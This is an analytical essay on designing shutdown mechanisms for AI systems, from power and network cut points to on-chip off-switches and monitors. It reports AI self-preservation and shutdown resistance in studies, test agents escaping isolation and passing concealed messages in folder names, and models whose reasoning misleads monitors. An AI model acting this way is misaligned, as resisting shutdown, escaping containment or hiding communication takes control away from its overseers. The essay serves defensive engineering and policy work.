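In 63,000 tests on seven models, Biyani and colleagues found that models failed to comply with genuine shutdown requests in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of cases across three sets of programming tasks. The highest rate for one model was 11.7 per cent when it could check a request's signature and 47.5 per cent when it couldn't. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models decisions about their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, often under conditions chosen to encourage resistance. The agents acted to protect themselves in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 per cent of those episodes the person did not get the outcome they needed. The rate of self-protection ranged from 4 to 64 per cent across models.

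Critics usually object that such tests are artificial. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and found none whose results could be confidently extended to real use. They judged that the evidence for self-preservation supported a rating of only "weakly plausible". Unclear instructions may also explain some results. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced one model's resistance to a misguided attempt to finish its task, and the resistance disappeared once the prompt gave shutdown priority. Thorstad adds that the best-known experiment involved no significant harm, so it is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a catastrophe.

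Doubts about whether these tests are realistic can be partly answered. When Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were in an evaluation, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68 to 60 per cent. Biyani and colleagues drew some of their tests from recorded sessions with real developers. These tests were about as hard for judge models to tell from real use as genuine transcripts were, and non-compliance was still 1.4 per cent. Uuk and colleagues also point out that it may be impossible to test the most dangerous behaviour both realistically and responsibly, so weak evidence of a danger does not show that the danger is absent.

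The objection that the tests are artificial matters less than it seems to for someone specifying a shutdown. If artificial tests can't show that a model would resist in an emergency, they can't show that it would comply either, and a design that relies on consent needs evidence that it would.

Low failure rates are also less reassuring for AI models than for fuse links. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9 per cent of cases in one collection but 11.7 per cent in another. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a situation that leads one copy to ignore an instruction may well affect all of them. Sending the instruction twice, or to a second copy, may therefore add little.

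### Asking first and cutting anyway

Consent can make a stop safer. A power cut leaves a task half-finished, while a cooperating system can save its work and hand over to a replacement. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system in charge of heavy machinery on a building site, where stopping all control at once might endanger people nearby. A corrigible system would also report a broken switch, which a fuse can't do. An instruction can also reach an agent running on hardware that the sender doesn't control.

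Designers can probably make consent more likely. In the SurvAIval tests, self-preservation blocked the outcome in 24 per cent of episodes when the agent faced permanent deletion, and in 12 per cent when it was offered a restricted mode instead. This is a practical reason to prefer a reversible off-switch to a kill switch. Clear instructions that a system can verify also help.

A system's consent can't replace the ability to cut it off, because the fault that calls for a shutdown may also remove that consent. Training can change how a model responds to shutdown. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained further on single answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. The model then argued for its own continuation in longer test conversations about shutdown and replacement. An operator who needs to stop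 a system because its training went wrong, or because someone has tampered with it, can't assume that it is still willing to stop.

A specification can require the operator to send the shutdown instruction, allow a set time for an orderly stop, and then cut the supply whatever the system has replied. Nothing the system sends should be able to cancel the cut or extend the time, which requires hardware separation between the system and the switch. The operator should also check from outside the system that it has stopped, since the agents' statements matched their actions in only 43 per cent of the episodes in which Zhang and colleagues found self-preservation.

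Being able to cut the supply does not justify running a system that is known to resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues think it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a capable system may find a way around limits that their designers thought were secure. If a system fails to stop when asked and the operator has to cut the supply, the operator should treat the failure as a fault and look for the cause before restoring the supply, as with a melted fuse link.

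## Choosing where to cut

A cutout has an obvious place on the pole, but a model service has many supplies. As Axios put it in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), "There's no single plug to pull." The operator has to choose which supply to cut, from one chip to the power line that feeds the site.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a possible cut by its level, owner and action. The level is the layer of technology where the cut happens, such as the network or the physical infrastructure. The owner is whoever has technical control at that level and can carry out an order, which may not be the company that developed the AI. The action can be surgical or blunt. In the network, it might block one address or break the connections among many. In the physical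 infrastructure, it might disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

Blunt actions do more collateral damage, so the guide tells policymakers to look for the least disruptive action that will end the incident. They also need to know who is responsible for that action and how to check that it worked. Blocking an address may be enough to stop someone who misuses a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped its test environment unnoticed may require several broad cuts at once, made by different parties.

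When cutting power, the designer must also check whether any equipment between the cut and the chips could keep them running.

### How power reaches the chips

Electricity usually reaches a data centre over one or more utility feeders. It passes through a transfer switch, which connects the building to either the utility or on-site generators, and then through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches the load to batteries when the utility's voltage sags or disappears. The power then runs through distribution panels to the server racks and their accelerators (GPUs and similar chips), which do most of a model's arithmetic.

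NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that the batteries take over instantly but hold only enough energy for a short disturbance or for the time a generator needs to start. The generator then feeds the UPS for as long as the outage lasts.

Some sites keep their batteries in centralised UPS units, which typically supply 2 to 5 megawatts each. Others put a small UPS in each rack, typically of 3 to 4 kilowatts. At the capacities NERC gives, a site with 100 megawatts of load would need 20 to 50 of the centralised units, or 25,000 to 33,000 of the rack units, before any spares. A rotary UPS uses a spinning flywheel instead of batteries to keep the power flowing while a diesel engine starts.

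Cutting the power stops the chips only if the cut is between them and the last source of stored energy. With a centralised UPS, someone can open its output or the panels downstream, but opening its input only switches the load to the batteries. If every rack has its own battery, the panels are too far upstream, and the cut has to be inside the racks. Many servers also have two power supplies on separate paths so that they keep running during maintenance on one, which means a cut has to open both paths.

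### Chips, racks and network cables

The narrowest cut is to a single accelerator, which the company that runs the servers can power down within seconds, usually through management software. A manufacturer could also build a chip that needs a regularly renewed licence to keep working. Shutting down one chip affects little else, but the model may keep running, because the software that manages a group of servers generally treats a dead chip as a hardware fault and starts a new replica on a healthy one. An operator who wants the model to stay off therefore has to disable that software too.

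Losing a chip disrupts training more than inference. The chips in a large training run usually exchange results at every step, so the loss of one can halt the whole run until the software restarts it from the last saved copy. Replicas that answer users' requests work more or less independently, so if one is lost, the others keep running.

A cut to a whole server or rack is easier to verify, because someone in the room can see that it is dark. In a colocation data centre, which rents space and power to firms that bring their own servers, both the tenant and the building's operator may be able to make the cut. A remotely switched power strip acts within a second or so, while a person opening breakers by hand needs a few minutes for a row of racks. Everything else in the rack also loses power, which may include other customers' work and the network switch that connects the rack to the rest of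 the hall. The model can keep running on other racks, or on the same rack if that rack has its own battery and the cut was made upstream of the battery.

Someone can instead disconnect the network and leave the chips running. The data centre's operator can disable its external connections in seconds or unplug the cables in minutes. This stops traffic for every customer behind those connections, including any hospitals or banks that share the building. Staff who monitor the cooling and power equipment remotely can also lose access to it.

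A network cut works only if it closes every path, and large sites buy several connections so that no single break can isolate them. They often keep a separate management link too, sometimes over a mobile network, so that engineers can reach the equipment when the main connections fail. Cutting the connections from outside the site is harder still. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report on whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity, points out that authorities would have to reach many private companies, and that any missed path is a problem. The site's own operator is in a much better position if it has an accurate list of the cables.

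### Emergency power-off

The closest thing to a hot stick in an American data centre is the emergency power-off control, a button that cuts power to a computer room. Under Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, the model code that most US states adopt in some form, the control must disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room, or in a designated zone of it, along with the dedicated cooling and ventilation. If the UPS is in the room, the control must also disconnect the batteries from their load, so that the equipment doesn't keep running on backup power.

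An emergency power-off button acts within seconds, and the people on the site control it. But it covers only one room or zone, so a model spread over several halls would keep running in the others until someone had pressed the button for each. Pressing it also stops everything else in that zone without warning.

Many operators lawfully avoid installing an emergency power-off button, because Article 645 is optional. Designers may use more convenient wiring methods, for instance under a raised floor, if they meet the article's conditions, which include the button, but they can leave it out if they follow the ordinary wiring rules. The code also lets some critical sites replace the button with an approved procedure for removing power, if they have fire detection and suppression and qualified staff are always available to advise the fire crew.

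Companies usually avoid the button because they fear a false trip. A company that has paid for duplicate feeds, batteries and generators doesn't want one button that defeats them all, and people have pressed such buttons by accident, sometimes mistaking them for a door release. This commercial worry is sensible, but a cover over the button removes much of the risk, and the code permits such measures.

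A fire in Strasbourg showed the danger of having no such control. On 10 March 2021, it destroyed SBG2, one of four data centres that the French company OVHcloud ran there, and damaged a second. According to press accounts of the local fire service's report, the site had no external switch to cut all its power. Firefighters met electrical arcs more than a metre long at the door of the power room, and isolating the supply took about three hours.

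The owner and the fire service both wanted the power off, and no software was resisting them. The delay came from the way the site was built. A site with several power sources that back each other up needs a way to turn them all off designed in advance, because a crew is unlikely to work one out during an emergency.

### Opening the utility feeder

If a line worker opens the cutout that feeds a house with its own generator, the lights go out for a few seconds, then the generator starts and the power returns. The visible gap in the cutout shows only that the line no longer feeds the house. A data centre also has generators, and its batteries supply power until they start.

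The utility controls the feeder and can open it very quickly, but the computers may keep running for days afterward. In the disturbance that NERC reviewed, protective equipment on a transmission line cleared each fault in 42 to 66 milliseconds.

Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They don't name the events in their summary, but the two best-documented ones that fit this description happened in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres.

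At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment tried to restore the line several times, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Some data centres had controls that counted the dips. Typically, three within a minute would switch the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid. Roughly 1,260 megawatts of that load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

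The other event was on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 a.m. According to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load transferred away from the grid at first. The sudden loss of load raised the voltage, which made another 1,099 megawatts transfer. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, a little less than the sum of the two waves. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation to PJM's operating committee, called it the largest load transfer PJM had experienced.

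In both events, the data centres' own equipment moved them to backup power, although no utility had disconnected them. That equipment responds to the voltage it receives, so it would almost certainly do the same if a utility opened the feeder on purpose. A substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025 may be a closer match for a deliberate cut. In the personal newsletter *Data Centers and Outages*, Gottlieb cites the state's environment department as saying that data centres there ran on backup power for several days.

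The 2026 event also shows that a feeder cut could disturb the grid. When a large load disconnects suddenly, the grid's frequency and voltage rise until operators reduce generation and adjust the voltage. In that event, PJM needed nine minutes to bring generation and load back within its limits. Cutting off one ordinary site would have a much smaller effect, but an order that dropped several thousand megawatts at once could push neighbouring data centres off the grid too, while all the sites kept computing.

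Some sites have no utility feeder to open because companies that can't wait for a grid connection are building their own power plants. *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (Fowlie, 2026) reports tracker figures of about 2 gigawatts of off-grid generation already supplying US data centres and another 90 gigawatts announced or planned. At these sites, whoever runs the power plant controls the switch.

Colgan and colleagues call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop", because of legal obstacles as well as backup generators. Their point about generators seems right for an emergency that lasts minutes or hours. In a longer one, opening the feeder at least limits how long the data center can run, because diesel generators run out of fuel unless someone delivers more.

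The five places to cut compare roughly as follows. The times for the equipment itself are ordinary engineering estimates and will vary by site.

| Cut | Who controls it | How quickly it acts | What else stops | What could keep the model running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Company that runs the servers | Seconds | Very little | Other replicas, automatic restart on another chip |
| Server or rack supply | Server owner, sometimes the building's operator | A second remotely, minutes by hand | Other work in the rack | Other racks, a battery inside the rack, a second power path |
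| Network link | Data centre operator, or outside carriers | Seconds on site, longer through carriers | Every customer's traffic, remote monitoring | The model keeps computing, and a missed link restores its reach |
| Building supply, with batteries | People on the site | Seconds where a button exists, perhaps hours where none does | Everything in the room or zone | Other rooms and other sites |
| Utility feeder | Utility or grid operator | Under a second to open | Possibly nothing in the building, but the grid may be disturbed | Batteries and generators, for days |

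### Rules for disconnecting large loads

Governments and grid operators already have some power to take data centres off the grid. The best-known law is Texas's Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, which applies to customers with a demand of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have arrangements, including equipment where necessary, that let their utility curtail them during firm load shed, the stage of an emergency when operators cut off customers to prevent the grid from collapsing. Before that stage, the state's grid operator can also require that large customers with backup generators either use them or reduce their demand.

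The purpose of the Texas provision, which news reports nicknamed a kill switch, is to keep the grid working. A data centre that switches to its own generators gives the grid all the relief the law is meant to provide, and its chips keep running as before.

The same is true of measures elsewhere. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). According to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability body, PJM warned on the evening of 2 July that large customers might have to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes. PJM did not use that procedure during the heatwave. In Mississippi, the utility Entergy warned Amazon that it would have to start taking the company's data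 centres off the grid at peak times, according to two people who spoke to The Information for *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*.

The next rules will mostly try to keep data centres connected. After the July 2026 event, the chair of PJM's operating committee complained that data centres were "disconnecting too early" in response to faults that the grid had cleared normally. Six days before the event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to write its first enforceable standards for computing loads and submit the initial set by the end of 2026. NERC and PJM each sent the commission proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM expects the minimum requirements for riding through voltage and frequency disturbances to come in 2027.

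The grid rules are still of some use for AI because they give utilities remotely operated switches, contact lists and some practice in using them. But a rule meant to stop an AI system would have to measure success at the server racks, because a meter at the edge of the site would read zero even if the model were still running on diesel generators.

### Guillotine's physical controls

Mickens and colleagues' *Guillotine* design combines several of these cuts under one set of controls. It is a hypervisor, a layer that controls what another program can use on a machine. The model runs on its own processor cores, called model cores, and the supervising software runs on separate hypervisor cores. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read its memory and power it down. The model can't access GPUs, storage or the network directly. It has to send each request to a hypervisor core, which checks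 it and passes it on.

Mickens and colleagues define six isolation levels:

1. **Standard.** The model may send and receive anything that the ordinary restrictions allow.
2. **Probation.** The hypervisor limits the model's inputs or outputs, keeps more detailed logs, or both.
3. **Severed.** The model can't use any outside device, but its cores stay powered so that the hypervisor can examine their memory.
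4. **Offline.** All model and hypervisor cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables in a way that people can reverse.
5. **Decapitation.** The kill switches damage the cables, so someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. **Immolation.** Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores, the cables, the cooling and the rest of the physical plant.

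Severed cuts off the model's devices, which should also stop most of its computation because the model needs the hypervisor's help to use the GPUs. Offline resembles a cutout that a worker has opened with a hot stick, and Decapitation resembles a melted fuse link. Immolation has no counterpart on a utility pole. It would destroy the copy of the weights in that building, along with everyone else's data there, but leave any copy elsewhere intact.

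A control console directs changes of level. It is connected to the hypervisor cores by dedicated wiring that the model can't reach. A detector in the hypervisor software can send the console an alarm. The software can move the system to a stricter level by itself but can never move it to a looser one. If the software fails one of its internal checks, it restarts into Offline.

The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange heartbeats, regular signals that show each side is still working. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes to Offline. This is a dead-man's switch, a device that stops a system unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. An attacker therefore gains nothing by cutting the console's cable, but a loose connector could shut down the whole service. Mickens and colleagues don't say how long the system should go without a heartbeat before it shuts down, and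 the length of that wait would largely determine how often it shuts down by mistake.

Seven administrators share the console. Any three can impose a stricter level, but five must agree to relax it. A model that tried to manipulate them would have to win over five to get itself released. It would also need five to block a restriction, because if it won over only four, the other three could still impose one. With three on its side, it could cause a needless shutdown or prevent a restart, both much less dangerous.

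All of this is a proposal. *Guillotine* is a workshop paper that reports no prototype, speed measurements or cost estimate. Some of the parts exist separately, including security hardware that requires several people's approval, tamper-resistant enclosures, and small hypervisors that researchers have proved free of certain kinds of error. Someone would still have to manufacture the special processors and build the kill switches. The switches may well be the easier part, since Mickens and colleagues take the idea from fail-safes in nuclear plants and aircraft.

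The design also doesn't specify where to cut the power. Offline disconnects the power lines "from the external world", but a switch at the edge of the building would leave the UPS and the generators able to power the racks. Powering down the cores solves this as long as the hypervisor hardware works. But Offline is meant for cases where that hardware fails, so the cable switches should go between the batteries and the racks.

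### Cutting power or cutting the network

A power cut and a network cut leave different things intact:

| | After a power cut between the batteries and the chips | After a complete network cut |
|---|---|---|
| The model's computation | Stops | Continues on the site |
| Working memory | Lost | Intact, and people can examine it |
| Weights and logs on disk | Intact | Intact |
| Machinery the model controls on the site | Loses its controller | Stays under the model's control |
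| Machinery it controls elsewhere | Loses its controller | Loses its controller |
| Its accounts, and programs it has started elsewhere | Intact | Intact |

Cutting the network first is quick, easy to reverse and preserves the contents of memory, which may be the best evidence of what the model was doing. It can also end most of the harm that a model does through websites, email or other companies' computers. But it can fail unnoticed, because if one link remains, the model may still be acting through it while nothing in the building looks different. A power cut in the right place is much easier to confirm, because a chip can't run without electricity.

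For most AI services, it would be reasonable to cut the network at once, allow a fixed period to copy the memory, and then cut the power between the batteries and the racks. If anyone finds traffic still leaving the building, operators should cut the power immediately. A model that controls machinery on the same site can still do so after a cut at the edge of the building, so the designer has to give the machinery its own stop and choose a safe state for it to enter when it loses its controller.

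## Choosing what sets off an automatic shutdown

A fuse link works without anyone's judgement because the large current that damages the transformer also melts the link. No physical quantity indicates harmful behaviour by an AI system in this way. A chip draws about the same power whether the model on it is writing a fraudulent email or an honest one.

Suppose a site has 100,000 similar chips, each drawing 1 kilowatt when busy, and a harmful job starts on 100 of them. If those 100 chips had been idle, the site's total draw of about 100 megawatts rises by at most 0.1 megawatts, or about 0.1 per cent. If they had been doing ordinary work, the total barely changes. The job resembles a fallen wire whose current is too small to melt the fuse, whereas a short circuit on the output of the 25 kVA transformer raised the transformer's current about fiftyfold. A power limit tight enough to catch the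 job would also trip whenever a few more customers logged on.

The designer therefore has to choose some other condition that tends to accompany danger and that a device can measure. These are the main candidates:

| Condition | What it catches | What it misses | Could the system influence the reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Large jobs, especially training | Small jobs, harmful requests among ordinary ones | It can't alter an outside meter, but it could change how it works |
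| Outgoing data volume | Bulk copying, for example of the weights | Short messages, commands, passwords | It could send data slowly or find a path with no meter |
| Elapsed time | Anything still running at the deadline | Anything that finishes sooner | Not if the clock is separate |
| Loss of a heartbeat | A broken link, a failed supervisor, some tampering | Harm while the heartbeat continues | Yes, if it can send or replay the signal |
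| Alarm from a monitor | Behaviour that looks dangerous | Behaviour that looks innocent | Yes, because it produces what the monitor examines |

### Meters, clocks and heartbeats

A power meter can recognise training more reliably from the rhythm of a site's power use than from the total. In a large training run, the chips compute together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated power readings, it caught at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute observations. Of the eight ways they tried to hide a run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector, though a full day of observation still caught at least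 87 per cent of the runs hidden that way. In small experiments, this method of hiding also required about two to four times as much computation to train a model equally well.

The detector responds to a regular cycle, whether or not the work is harmful. Other work with a similar cycle also sets it off, and a model that is answering requests has no such cycle. Size matters too. In the simulation, the main run took 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power, and small training jobs with 1.25 per cent each counted as normal background. The harmful job on 100 chips would be about a twelfth the size of one of those. Nor could a shutdown act on single five-minute readings, because a day has 288 of them, and 1 per cent of 288 is about three false alarms a day. (The day-long test is much stricter, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run.)

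A meter on each chip gives more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single GPU and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Their classifier is a small trained model, so a shutdown that relied on it would still depend on machine learning. Using the chips' built-in power readings would avoid adding 100,000 probes, but ordinary software reports those readings. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that this software could invent them or replay a recording of an innocent job. An AI system that had taken over the software could do the same.

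Outgoing data is easy to count without a trained model. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so sending out a complete copy would take 81 days under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day. The limit would do little against an agent that needs to send only a few words. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents passed messages to one another in the names of folders on an internal server and shared 14 sets of login credentials, all of which would fit in a short email.

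A timer is probably the easiest condition to keep out of the system's control. A separate clock opens the switch after, say, eight hours, whatever the system has been doing. This limits how long an unnoticed problem can last, although eight hours may be long enough for an agent to do harm. Nearly every trip will interrupt harmless work, but operators know when it is coming and can save that work first, so the interruption is much less disruptive than an unexpected one.

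If the switch trips when a heartbeat signal stops, as in the *Guillotine* design, someone has to decide how long it should wait. Suppose a signal goes out every second and the network loses 1 in 1,000 at random. A switch that trips on one missing signal would trip about 86 times a day, while one that waits for three in a row would trip about once in 32 years. Real networks lose signals in bursts, as when a cable fails, so the wait has to be longer than a typical outage. The heartbeat also has to come from something that would stop in an emergency, because a signal from the model's own server could easily continue while the model did harm.

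### Alarms from a monitor

Only a monitor examines what the system is doing. It is usually another AI model, which checks the first model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, but those monitors were not running on the tests involved. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour during the investigation.

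Results look worse in tests with specially designed attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic, another leading AI developer, ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 every time and missed 20 every time. It must have caught the other 12 in only some trials, so a single trial would catch between 23 and 47 per cent of the attacks on average. Running the monitor again helps catch those 12 but probably not the 20 it always missed.

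A system can influence this kind of alarm because it writes the text that the monitor checks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research, including Anthropic's, in which a model's chain of thought did not always reflect its motives. OpenAI has also added classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token, a small piece of text. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that they require roughly 20 per cent more computing. A model probably can't fool such a classifier through its choice of words alone, but the classifier is also a trained model and can make mistakes.

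### How many trips would be real

Even a good detector will produce mostly false trips if dangerous events are rare. Suppose a dangerous event happens on 1 day in 10,000. The detector catches 90 per cent of these events and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the site can expect:

- 1 dangerous day, which the detector catches with a probability of 0.9
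- 9,999 ordinary days, on which the detector raises about 100 false alarms

If every alarm trips the shutdown, only 0.9 of about 101 trips will be real, or 0.89 per cent. The site will have three or four false trips a year. More generally, if *p* is the chance of a dangerous event on a given day, *d* is the share of events that the detector catches and *f* is its daily false-alarm rate, the share of trips that are real is:

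*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every dangerous event would raise this share only to 0.99 per cent. Reducing false alarms helps far more. For half of all trips to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to 0.009 per cent a day, or about one false alarm every 30 years.

Requiring two detectors to agree also helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent detectors with the original figures would both raise a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, and 81 per cent of dangerous events would set off both. Dangerous events would then cause about 45 per cent of trips. That improvement disappears if the same harmless events, such as unusually large training runs, set off both detectors.

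The rarity of the danger matters as much as the quality of the detector. When a developer tests hacking agents with their safeguards turned off, something dangerous might happen on 1 day in 100. About 48 per cent of the original single detector's alarms would then be correct. It might be reasonable to let that detector trigger an automatic shutdown in a test laboratory, but only notify someone at an ordinary data centre.

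### Automatic action or a human decision

Automatic shutdown can be worthwhile even if almost every trip is false. The original example has about 111 false trips for each dangerous event caught, so an automatic trip is justified if stopping a real event prevents more than 111 times the harm that a false trip causes. That may well be true of a research experiment, where a false trip loses a few hours of computing. Automatic shutdown is much harder to justify in a building that also runs other people's services, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends not housing important non-AI computing in the same data centre as AI.

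A person can filter out false alarms but takes time and may decide wrongly. On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a way into the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, and the activity continued. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. Stopping the test might not have prevented it, because the agents got out by a different route after OpenAI had rebuilt the server.

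OpenAI has since changed what responders must do when they are unsure. Its monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default, but the agents could still have an hour to act, which may be too long. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers, and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

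The designer can also make the automatic step less drastic. An alarm could immediately close the network connection or pause one job, then give a person a fixed time to cancel before the power goes off. In *The AI Kill Switch*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Malek (2026) designed a circuit that slows a model by reducing the shared memory available to a GPU's cores. The blog haiyuem proposes a stop button that restricts memory bandwidth, because AI depends on it more than many other GPU workloads do. Other programs on the same chip could then keep running with less disruption. Slowing a model by mistake would do less damage than cutting its power, but a slowed model might still finish something harmful.

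### Petrie's embedded off-switch

A dead-man's switch trips when permission is absent, so it doesn't have to detect danger. One example is a train control that applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building dead-man's switches into AI chips. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet, but the same chip can't run for long if it needs regular permission. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and would work as follows:

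1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero, so the operation it controls can't run.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one use only. It is 128 bits long, so a repeat is extremely unlikely.
3. The chip sends the nonce to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
4. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for that nonce and sends the licence back.
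5. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
7. If the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the operation it controls. The chip then can't compute correctly until a new licence arrives.

An attacker could record a simple heartbeat and replay it later. The nonce prevents this because an old licence won't work once the block has switched to a different random number.

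Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would contain about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. They would also take up about 0.5 per cent of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits.

A licence would last for a period such as several days, so that if the network failed, someone would have time to restore it or carry new licences to the site before the chips stopped. That length makes the design slow in an emergency. If the authoriser grants a three-day licence and changes its mind an hour later, the chip can run for nearly three more days. At half speed, the licence would last twice as long, because the allowance counts operations rather than hours. Cutting the power sets the allowance back to zero, so the chip needs a new licence before it can work again, much as an open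 cutout stays open until someone closes it.

The design exists only on paper. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) classifies embedded off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari also cites an estimate that chip mechanisms of this general kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Petrie acknowledges that a design flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work.

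The blocks also don't specify when the authoriser should refuse a licence, which Petrie treats as outside the paper's scope. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests licences that expire after a set time or a set amount of computation, so that governments could pause AI development by not renewing them. These limits are easy to define, but they would stop harmless jobs as well as harmful ones. Ansari describes a milder scheme in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Across 100,000 chips, that would leave the computing power of 1,000 chips at full speed, ten times what the harmful job in the earlier example used.

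### A chip that waits for an "off" signal

Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, another Princeton undergraduate thesis, designed a chip that runs normally until an outside monitor sends a 64-byte message telling it to stop. A circuit on the chip picks up the message from memory traffic, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the model. The circuit checks the message against a stored secret key and rejects replayed messages. If the message is valid, the circuit disables or slows the chip.

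Forzani tested the circuit in hardware-design code for two GPU designs. It would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's die and take about 1,376 clock cycles to check a message, or just over a microsecond at a billion cycles a second. Petrie's chip, by contrast, could run for days after the authoriser's last approval.

If the monitor breaks down or someone blocks its message, Forzani's chip keeps running. Petrie's chip eventually stops if the authoriser breaks down or someone blocks its licences, even when nothing dangerous is happening. A designer could use both designs, with an "off" signal for speed and an expiring licence in case the signal never arrives. The signal would still depend on the monitor detecting the danger.

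### Nvidia's case against built-in kill switches

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, opposes both kinds of control if someone other than the user holds them. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out this position in August 2025, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). China's internet regulator had just questioned Nvidia about its H20 chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Meanwhile, US Representative Bill Foster wanted to prevent AI chips from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

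NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. GPUs also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so an attack could do serious harm. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake, and to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages and turned out to have fundamental security flaws.

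CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends a US bill that would require companies to check that exported AI chips stay where they are allowed to be. It points out that the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch. A location check can measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return, without reading data or disabling anything, whereas the Clipper chip gave the government access to private communications. This is a good defence of location checks but not of kill switches, which the fund says it doesn't want either.

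Petrie's design answers part of the security objection. The chip stores only a public key, so an attacker gains nothing by extracting it. Someone who steals the private key can keep chips running without permission but can't use it to turn them off. In Forzani's design, the chip holds a secret, and anyone who obtains that secret could forge an "off" signal. Nvidia's worry about hackers therefore applies more strongly to a chip that runs until it receives an "off" signal. It still applies to Petrie's, because an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence.

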